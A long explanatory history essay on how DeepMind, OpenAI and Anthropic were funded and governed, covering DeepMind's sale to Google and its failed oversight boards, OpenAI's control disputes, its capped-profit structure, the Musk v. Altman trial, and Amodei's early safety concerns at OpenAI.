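Thiel's firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million DeepMind initially raised. He had at least two reasons. The idea was unpopular enough to fit his theory of where to find great companies, and he wanted the technology soon. Hodson reports that at the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up.

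Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that the money, which he called a "derisively small amount", bought half the company. That price valued DeepMind at about $4 million. Hassabis accepted because nobody else would invest in a company whose first product was more than a decade away. People who worked there describe a ten-year plan to build a program with the thinking power of a rodent.

In late 2012 Thiel declined to keep funding the company. His partners kept asking what the product was, and Hassabis answered that AGI would be the biggest invention in history. Mallaby adds that Thiel now found DeepMind too expensive and AI too mainstream. Very few people had heard of AGI in 2012, but that autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto had published a program that was surprisingly good at recognizing objects in photographs. Large companies, including Google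 and Microsoft, had started to compete for people who could do such work. An investor who looks for ideas that others reject has less reason to stay when large companies want them too.

### Why DeepMind sold itself

Hinton and two of his students put themselves up for auction. Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and that Google won at $44 million. That was nearly twenty times Thiel's first investment in DeepMind.

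Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But he now had to match what the largest technology companies paid their researchers, and he decided to sell. According to millicosm's summary of Mallaby, Hassabis was by then spending half his time in California asking for money and hated it.

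Hodson disagrees with this account. He wrote in 2019 that Hassabis didn't need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Both accounts could be right. DeepMind may have had enough money to pay its staff in 2013 but not enough to keep them, or to buy the computers it would need over the next ten or twenty years. People familiar with the decision say the founders thought Google's money would help the company survive and leave them free to do science. A shortage of money seems to be the main reason for the sale, though DeepMind was short only compared with what Google could spend.

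Google had two rivals for DeepMind. One was Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted it for Facebook. Hassabis went to dinner at his house partly to hurry Google along. Mallaby says that Hassabis tested him by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, found him as excited about those as about AI, and concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand why AI mattered more. Metz and colleagues instead report that the founders turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg wouldn't accept their safety conditions, though he offered them more money than Google did.

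The other rival was Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis told him that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars. In late 2013, he and Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's firm, tried to assemble their own bid. They called Hassabis on Skype, and Musk told him that Google's co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computing power.

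Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a price it has never disclosed. Estimates run from $400 million to more than $650 million, and both Mallaby and Metz and colleagues put it at around the top of that range. A regulatory filing gave Hassabis 21 percent of the company, which comes to

0.21 × $650 million ≈ $136 million,

the sum reported by Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and other early investors at 5,000 percent, enough to turn £1.4 million into about £71 million in a little over three years.

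If Metz and colleagues are right about Facebook, the founders gave up some money for the sake of safety. But they still became very rich, and nobody has said how much larger Facebook's offer was.

### The conditions

The founders asked that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) revealed the board almost immediately. The contract behind it stayed secret for five years, until Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. According to his source, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it.

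This was an unusual concession from a buyer, because Google was paying hundreds of millions of dollars without getting full control over the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. But the board's main power applied to AGI, which didn't exist, so someone would first have to decide that it had arrived. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, which means they would have been judging their own work. The people the contract was supposed to protect couldn't enforce it or even read it. DeepMind wouldn't answer Hodson's detailed questions, and neither company had made the members' names public.

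### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member. According to millicosm, Hassabis had invited him to prevent hard feelings about the sale. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended, as did Page, who had quarreled with Musk a month earlier over whether it would matter if machines replaced people.

Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious because he had invited them in good faith and believed they had used what they heard against him. The board held only that one meeting, according to R&D World.

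Google deserves little of the blame for the board's failure. The board needed people who understood AI, worried about it, and had enough standing to argue with Google. Few people in 2015 met that description, and some of them were rich enough to start their own lab. Musk had also just lost a bidding war for DeepMind, the company he was supposed to oversee. A board seat gave him information about DeepMind but little control over it, and because he feared Google's control of AI, he had a reason to start another lab.

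OpenAI's founding also undermined Hassabis's larger plan. Even a perfect board at DeepMind could have restrained only DeepMind, and its members would now have had to consider that any delay might let another lab take the lead.

### Project Mario

Google reorganized in 2015 under a holding company called Alphabet, which allowed some of its units to become separate companies. The self-driving car project, now Waymo, soon became one, and Hassabis wanted the same for DeepMind. Three people familiar with the effort say that Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, its chief financial officer, opposed him. The executives argued that AI was too strategically important to give up, and that DeepMind had only Google as a customer, while Waymo could expect many.

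DeepMind's leaders kept pushing for independent oversight in a campaign they called Project Mario, which Mallaby describes in a part of his book excerpted in the magazine *Colossus*. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet would have owned the company but held only a third of the votes. In any dispute between the companies, each side would have needed at least two of the independents to win, so the right to choose them would have been extremely valuable.

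The founders also had a plan to raise $5 billion and leave Google to set up on their own. Hoffman promised $1 billion, although he was already an OpenAI donor. Other reporting supports Mallaby's account of how far the plan went. Three people familiar with a 2017 staff retreat in Scotland recall Hassabis and his colleagues announcing that they planned to break away from Google.

Whether $5 billion would have been enough depends on which year's costs one uses. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, after charging other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without Alphabet as a customer, it would have needed roughly

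£282 million + £54 million = £336 million,

or about $430 million a year, so $5 billion would have lasted more than eleven years. But DeepMind's costs didn't stay at that level. British filings for the five years to 2024 show it using more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses, about $1.9 billion a year. At that rate the money would have run out in less than three years. Nobody in 2017 could have known this, but Hassabis would probably have gone back to the fundraising he had sold the company to escape.

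Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in the 2015 reorganization, objected to the plan. Page had wanted to acquire DeepMind and sympathized with Hassabis, but he was no longer running Google day to day. Mallaby portrays Pichai as more interested in what AI could do for Google soon than in AGI. That is a little unfair to Pichai, who had reasonable grounds to object, since Google was paying for nearly all of DeepMind's work and its products increasingly depended on AI. When DeepMind's founders asked for a legal structure that nonprofits use, Google cited the money it had already put in, according to The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

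The talks continued until April 2021, when Hassabis told staff on a video call that they were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google had called them off. Mallaby's excerpt gives the impression that they ended earlier. Hassabis also said that an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

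### The health panel

A smaller attempt at oversight had already failed by then. In February 2016 Suleyman started a health division, whose app was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed confidential medical records, so he set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. Britain's information commissioner later found that one partner hospital had broken the law in handling patients' data.

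Panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticize the company in public.

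Huppert had a point, but publicity couldn't stop Google from moving DeepMind's health division into its own new health business in November 2018. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contracts had moved yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent. Google then disbanded the panel, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*.

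### Why bargaining power wasn't enough

DeepMind's leaders had a lot to bargain with. Many of their researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Facebook or Apple would gladly have hired them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which brought Google excellent publicity. But the founders' position had been strongest in January 2014, when they could still sell to another company. After the sale Google was the only shareholder, and the founders' remaining threat was to resign.

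If the founders had resigned, they would have lost their code and access to Google's computers. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had also delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale. The safety terms were also harder to enforce than the payment. Google had to pay for the shares whether or not the board ever met again, but oversight required the company's cooperation year after year, including from executives who had not agreed to it in 2014.

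The founders' beliefs determined the conditions they asked for, but Google owned the capital and decided what they got. Neither of the original conditions seems to have survived. millicosm writes that by August 2026 there was no oversight committee and Google was selling military technology to the government. Staff were fighting over defense contracts that summer, according to Fortune (2026).

That is only part of the explanation, because the founders wanted two different things, independence from Google and oversight by outsiders. People who know Hassabis say that he wanted autonomy partly because he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed to him that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. This limit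 would not have depended on Google's board, but Hassabis declined it, according to four people familiar with the episode. An independent DeepMind might have been more careful than Google, but Hassabis would still have preferred to go ahead on his own.

Mallaby also thinks the sale was a triumph because, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations, Hassabis had persuaded Americans to put nearly a billion dollars a year into research in London. That research included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) similarly argues that Google gave DeepMind the steady supply of cash that OpenAI and Anthropic still have to look for. The deal was a good way to fund science, but it worked against the goal of keeping AGI out of one company's hands.

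### Hassabis on the race

When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022, Mallaby went to see Hassabis and asked how he felt. "This is war," Hassabis said. The following spring, Google merged its other main AI lab, Google Brain, into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. He had failed to get DeepMind out of Google, and he now ran most of Google's AI research.

He hasn't always sounded happy about being in the race. In a 2025 interview with the Guardian, he said that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and produced more work like AlphaFold. That fits his original plan, in which one careful team took its time. It is also a convenient view for the head of a lab that a competitor's product had caught unprepared. He was more cheerful in June 2026, when an interviewer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) asked what had gone to plan since 2010. He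 said the broad outline had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

He no longer talks as if one group should build AI alone. Fortune (2026) reported that at an event that April, he argued that AI's makers "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." and gave this as a reason for keeping DeepMind in London. According to Fortune, some of his staff doubted that it would stay there in any meaningful sense and described steady background pressure to move things to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Google denied that power was shifting and said the lab would keep its research autonomy.

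On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management, reports to Pichai and doesn't have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody had pushed him out and that he had never found much satisfaction in being a technology executive. Three weeks before stepping down, he had proposed his standards body for advanced AI, which would answer to the federal government rather than to any lab's owner.

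## Why did people who feared AI found OpenAI?

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

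This exchange is public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, in The Verge, lists the trial exhibits, and OpenAI has published other messages in its own defense.

### The case for a rival to Google

In his email, Altman assumes that AI will arrive whatever he does, that it matters who builds it first, and that Google is a bad candidate. To justify a new lab, he also needed to believe that it had a real chance of beating Google and that its arrival wouldn't make everyone hurry. He discusses neither point in the email. Whether or not the argument is sound, there is fairly good evidence that Altman believed it. He wrote in private, before there was any money in the project, and only three months after telling readers of his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might end humanity. But he was also pitching to Musk, a rich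 man who had tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind and would want to hear that "someone other than Google" should build AI first.

Altman told Musk that the project would aggressively support regulation. But a month later, he proposed delaying a public letter about regulation until the lab was under way. He could then release it with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed.

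Musk's distrust of Google was partly personal. He and Larry Page had been close friends. Metz and colleagues report that the two argued about AI after dinner at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page expected that people would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favors his own species over the digital life of the future. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men debate, gives a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

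Page's position has some merit. If a machine could have experiences as rich as a person's, it would be hard to justify valuing it less merely because it is made of silicon. But nobody knows whether machines can have experiences at all, and if they can't, a future without people might contain nothing of value. Musk could also answer that people are entitled to object to their own replacement, however impressive the replacement is. The quarrel gave him a new reason to fear Google, because if its engineers accidentally lost control of a machine, one of its founders might not mind.

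The quarrel probably strengthened Musk's commitment to OpenAI, but it can't have prompted the plan if the July date is right, because Altman had sent him a detailed proposal on June 24 and Musk had answered the same day, "Agree on all". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a similar argument at a party in 2013, so the quarrel may have happened more than once.

### A nonprofit with a board of the willing

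In the June proposal, the mission was to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't clear what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. All five were technology entrepreneurs or investors, and none was an AI researcher.

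Altman also wanted to separate the researchers' pay from what they built. A researcher who gets rich only if a system ships has a reason to overlook its dangers. He therefore suggested a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator's startups, whose value would not depend on the lab's work. Early offer letters promised $175,000 a year and 0.25 percent of each group of startups that Y Combinator funded while the researcher was there.

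By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and employment contracts would mention the rule. The rule applied only to release, so it would not have stopped the lab from building a dangerous system.

Musk objected that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary confused people's incentives, and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would "probably" be better. That remark became important nine years later, when he sued OpenAI for having a for-profit arm.

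The founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, that they should announce $1 billion, and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided. Far less arrived. In a post published that March in answer to his first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. That makes

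$45 million + $90 million = $135 million,

or roughly 13.5 percent of the pledge. Musk's own figure for his share, in testimony that Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, quotes, is $38 million.

The researchers gave up money too. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers. OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked for a personal promise to ignore other bids. Two months later, Greg Brockman noted that Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. Even with some startup shares included, that person was probably giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the researchers believed in the project, though they show only what the researchers would risk themselves.

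DeepMind also comes up often in the recruiting emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be terrible news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating a true general intelligence would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. On that estimate he had little time to set up a competitor, and he told Brockman to offer good researchers whatever it took.

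### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

The name OpenAI suggested publishing research as a remedy for concentrated power, since nobody could monopolize what was public. In its launch announcement, OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. Brockman explained the theory in draft answers to a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that if many AI systems had about the same abilities, they could keep any single bad actor in check.

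Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had objected within a week of the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that the theory works only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. If a machine could instead go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and making it safe took extra work, a careful team would want to stop and do that work. But if the designs were public, a careless team could skip it and switch the machine on first. The good machines would then have no time to catch up with the bad one.

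On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour, Sutskever had accurately summarized Alexander's argument and accepted its conclusion. He replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

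Sutskever postponed the problem Alexander raised but didn't refute him, and he left open who would decide that the time for secrecy had come. He added in a parenthesis that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". In the main text of its 2024 post, OpenAI quotes the email to show that Musk never expected it to give AGI away, but the quotation stops before the parenthesis. Researchers like to publish, so for Sutskever openness was partly a way to hire them, though an outsider could reasonably have taken the name OpenAI as a promise.

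The founders did partly disclose the qualification, though. Brockman's answers for Wired also mentioned that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved them.

Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, objected to openness on commercial grounds. He told Musk that a small lab that publishes its best ideas is working for its largest competitor "for free", because Google could copy the ideas and run them on far more computers. If he was right, openness strengthened Google, the company OpenAI existed to oppose. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI finally told the public that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

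### The price of AGI

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees and about 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems. Sutskever argued in a series of updates that 600 was far too few. Researchers learn by running an experiment, looking at the result and trying again, and they lose their train of thought if each attempt takes much longer than ten days. The largest model they can usefully study is therefore the largest one their computers can train in that time. New techniques had just made it possible to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, so money could buy results that academic labs couldn't match.

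He wanted 5,000 processors as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million to buy and up to $6 million to run for a year. After that the spending would have to grow exponentially. He expected AGI to need less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would have a real chance of producing it if someone had found the right algorithm.

These forecasts were too optimistic. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. The $11 billion that investors sent OpenAI in November 2026 is already more than he estimated the whole job would cost. But even $10 billion was about 74 times what the nonprofit ever raised in donations. The founders could accept that someone else would build AGI, raise money differently, or find a government to pay. In July, Brockman emailed Musk a plan to run a nonprofit until the end of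 2017, then a for-profit company, and then a "[g]overnment project" at a date he marked with question marks.

On August 11, an OpenAI program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. That night, Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

### Who would control the company?

The founders agreed on a for-profit company fairly quickly and then spent six weeks arguing over who would control it. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the title of chief executive. One proposed division gave him 51.20 percent and each of the other three, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 11.01 percent. Together they would have held

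51.20% + 3 × 11.01% = 84.23%,

leaving 15.77 percent for employees and everybody else. A timeline that OpenAI (2024) published in December of that year doesn't give these figures, but it includes text messages from early September between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to the lab. According to the messages, Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent.

The board mattered more than the shares. In mid-September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that the other three founders hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, but this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members. His four seats would go from

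4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57 percent of the votes to 4 ÷ 16 = 25 percent.

He called a quarter his minimum comfort level and accepted that he should probably lose if everyone else they invited was against them.

The weakness was in the rule for adding directors, which required the consent of all but one of the existing members. Any two members could therefore block a new director. Because Musk would have the right to appoint four, his control would shrink only if his appointees allowed it. He may well have intended them to, but the arrangement would not have required it.

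Brockman and Sutskever had already told Zilis that they couldn't give up their demands for an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI and a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. He nevertheless had his wealth manager register a company for the project, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on September 15.

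Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email he had written with Brockman, titled "Honest Thoughts". They said they had nearly agreed to Musk's terms and now thought this was a mistake. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had fought so hard for control of the company that they expected him to keep it. They rejected his reassurance that they could always leave, because once a company was on its way to AGI it would matter far more than any individual in it. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, and they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

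They also had doubts about Altman. He too wanted to be chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of making money in two or three years distract them from the question of control.

This is the best argument in the correspondence, because it doesn't depend on whether Musk was a good person. A company that is safe only while its leader has good intentions isn't safe, whether the leader is Musk, Altman or Hassabis. Musk could fairly reply that he was paying for most of OpenAI. He answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay with the nonprofit. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

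According to OpenAI, Musk withheld money during the talks, and Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk complained that autumn that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash and that people whose names were on the website had given nothing. If he had already paid in his full $38 million, total donations came to

$38 million ÷ 0.7 ≈ $54 million,

so everyone else had given only about $16 million by then. DeepMind's founders had lost their independence to an owner. OpenAI had no owner, but it depended on one donor so heavily that he could bring it close to a halt by not paying.

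### What Brockman wrote in his journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, and in January 2026 they quoted several damaging lines from an entry dated November 6, 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer passages in response.

Musk had by then asked his partners to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for a time or recruit each other's staff. Brockman and Sutskever talked it over at breakfast and concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "it was a lie". In his filing, Musk presented this as worry about concealing their plans. In context, it seems more like a reason to refuse a promise they might break, and OpenAI maintains that they never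 made it.

Other lines in the entry are harder to explain away. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. He also thought that taking the nonprofit away from Musk and converting it "without him" would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI points out that it did not remove Musk, that Sutskever thought doing so would be wrong, and that Musk later left by his own choice. But the entry shows that Brockman saw the moral objection to a for-profit OpenAI without Musk more than a year before it was created.

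Tom's Hardware quotes a journal passage that OpenAI's rebuttal does not address, in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Greed is a poor explanation of why he joined OpenAI, since he took a modest salary to work at a nonprofit. But by 2017 he was thinking about wealth and the mission together, and his stake was eventually worth at least twenty times the $1 billion he had in mind.

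OpenAI, Musk's opponent in the lawsuit, claims that he wanted majority ownership to help him accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI after him. He also reportedly said he needed full control because not having it had hurt him in the past.

### Musk leaves

Staying a nonprofit was still possible in late 2017, at least for a while. Zilis reported that Altman saw a path to tens of millions of dollars in donations. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and whose foundation was a donor, disliked the idea of a for-profit, and Altman thought Karnofsky might offer more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI dropped it. A hundred million dollars would have paid for a respectable research lab, but it was 1 percent of what Sutskever thought AGI would cost.

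The founders briefly considered selling digital tokens to the public to raise $10 billion, and some of the safety staff objected. Musk refused to support the sale and told the others on January 31, 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He favored Karpathy's idea of attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for AI research by selling self-driving cars. The others didn't want to work for Tesla. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had noted that Tesla's duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

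In his reply to Musk that evening, Brockman wanted to "[t]ry our best to remain a non-profit", because the lab's duty should be to humanity, and he wanted more work on safety because "[i]t doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But he listed both under the heading "Moral high ground", which he described as the lab's biggest tool. He seems to have believed in the principle and also valued the publicity it brought.

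Musk left the board in February, publicly citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work. In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" and told his former partners to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

OpenAI's charter came out between those two dates, and Musk, who saw a draft, thought it sounded fine. In it, OpenAI warned of a late race toward AGI with no time for safety, and made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This addressed the worry that a new lab would speed up a race. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and in the 2017 emails its founders had described the leader of the most likely one as a possible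 dictator.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a structure that it hoped would let it raise money from investors without giving them control. The nonprofit created a company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes and pay employees partly in equity. It was a capped-profit company, meaning that each investor's total return was limited. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, and any returns above that belonged to the nonprofit.

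Suppose a fund put in $10 million and its stake would otherwise have paid out $3 billion. The fund would keep

100 × $10 million = $1 billion,

and the nonprofit would get the remaining $2 billion. A hundredfold return is rare even among a venture fund's best investments, so the cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI did astonishingly well. The founders thought it might. An AGI could be worth so much, in their view, that nearly all the money would lie above the cap. Zilis had reported a year earlier that Altman was considering 50 times, so the final terms were twice as generous to investors.

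The more important safeguards concerned power. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

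On paper, OpenAI's structure was much stronger than DeepMind's agreement with Google. The board didn't have to ask an owner for permission, because the nonprofit had written the rules before the investors arrived. Its weakness was that directors who used their powers against investors might find it hard to raise the next billion, and OpenAI had already said publicly that it would need many billions. The board also had close ties to the business. Three of its eight members worked for the company, and a fourth, Hoffman, had helped lead the first round of investment.

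Microsoft became OpenAI's first large outside investor in July 2019, when it put in $1 billion, the same amount the donors had pledged in 2015. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and one of the terms was that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk told Altman the offer made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the condition. By 2019 Musk had left OpenAI. When Altman sent him a draft of the capped-profit announcement, he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined.

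Musk changed his tone in October 2022, when he read that investors were valuing OpenAI at about $20 billion. He texted Altman that this was a "bait and switch". Altman agreed that it "feels bad" but said the lab had needed too much capital for any other structure to work.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, months after starting xAI. According to Fortune (2024), he alleged that OpenAI had strayed from its mission to build responsible AI and become beholden to Microsoft. A later version of the case reached trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

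Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity". In this account, Musk gave about $38 million to a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman used it to build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and enrich themselves. Some of the best evidence for this was Brockman's journal, which showed him thinking about his own fortune and leaving Musk behind. Musk asked for $134 billion in damages and for OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, according to Legum. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board.

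OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). The 2017 emails also helped their case. Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself, had registered a company for it, and had left after failing to get control. OpenAI could add that the charity still exists, with a stake in the business that it valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Altman testified in his own defense on May 12 (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

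The emails damage both sides. They make it hard to believe that Musk objected to profit itself, because in 2017 he fought for majority ownership of a for-profit company. But his inconsistency doesn't show that his former partners stuck to the mission, since his complaint that OpenAI changed its purpose could be selfish and still be correct.

The jury did not have to settle that question because it found on May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. He had seen the draft announcement of the capped-profit company almost five years before his first lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

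Musk dismissed the verdict as a calendar technicality. He said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that "[t]he only question is WHEN they did it!" He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the precedent would discourage charitable giving. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on an appeal.

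## Why did Anthropic and later companies break away?

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after its other founders refused to let him control it. At the end of 2020, seven employees left to start Anthropic, mainly because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders with what the group was making. The seven had run much of OpenAI's research. One of them, Dario Amodei, had led the work on GPT-3, a language model that wrote far more fluently than earlier ones.

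### The quarrel inside OpenAI

Amodei turned down an invitation to help found OpenAI in 2015 and joined the following year. Much of what outsiders know about his time there comes from an August 2026 profile in The Information, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Seven people who worked with him say he kept trying to gain more control over the technology they were building.

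One dispute was about secrecy. In 2018 Amodei began pushing OpenAI to check its papers for "information hazards", knowledge that is dangerous for people to have. Employees were used to reading each other's code and messages, but his teams made many of theirs private. He often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out paper copies. Sutskever had written in 2016 that the lab should share less as it got closer to AGI, and Amodei acted as if the lab were already close.

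Whether this seemed sensible depended on what people thought of the models. Some colleagues found GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, primitive and full of mistakes. Amodei was alarmed that it could attempt almost any question and would clearly improve with more data and computing power. He later said he hadn't known whether he was crazy or prescient. One former executive says that in 2019 the safety team worried that GPT-3, then unfinished, might already be AGI, and that this worry delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. The team seemed like a priesthood to this executive. GPT-3 turned out not to be AGI, so the colleagues who wanted to get on with business had a point, but Amodei was right about how much the models would improve.

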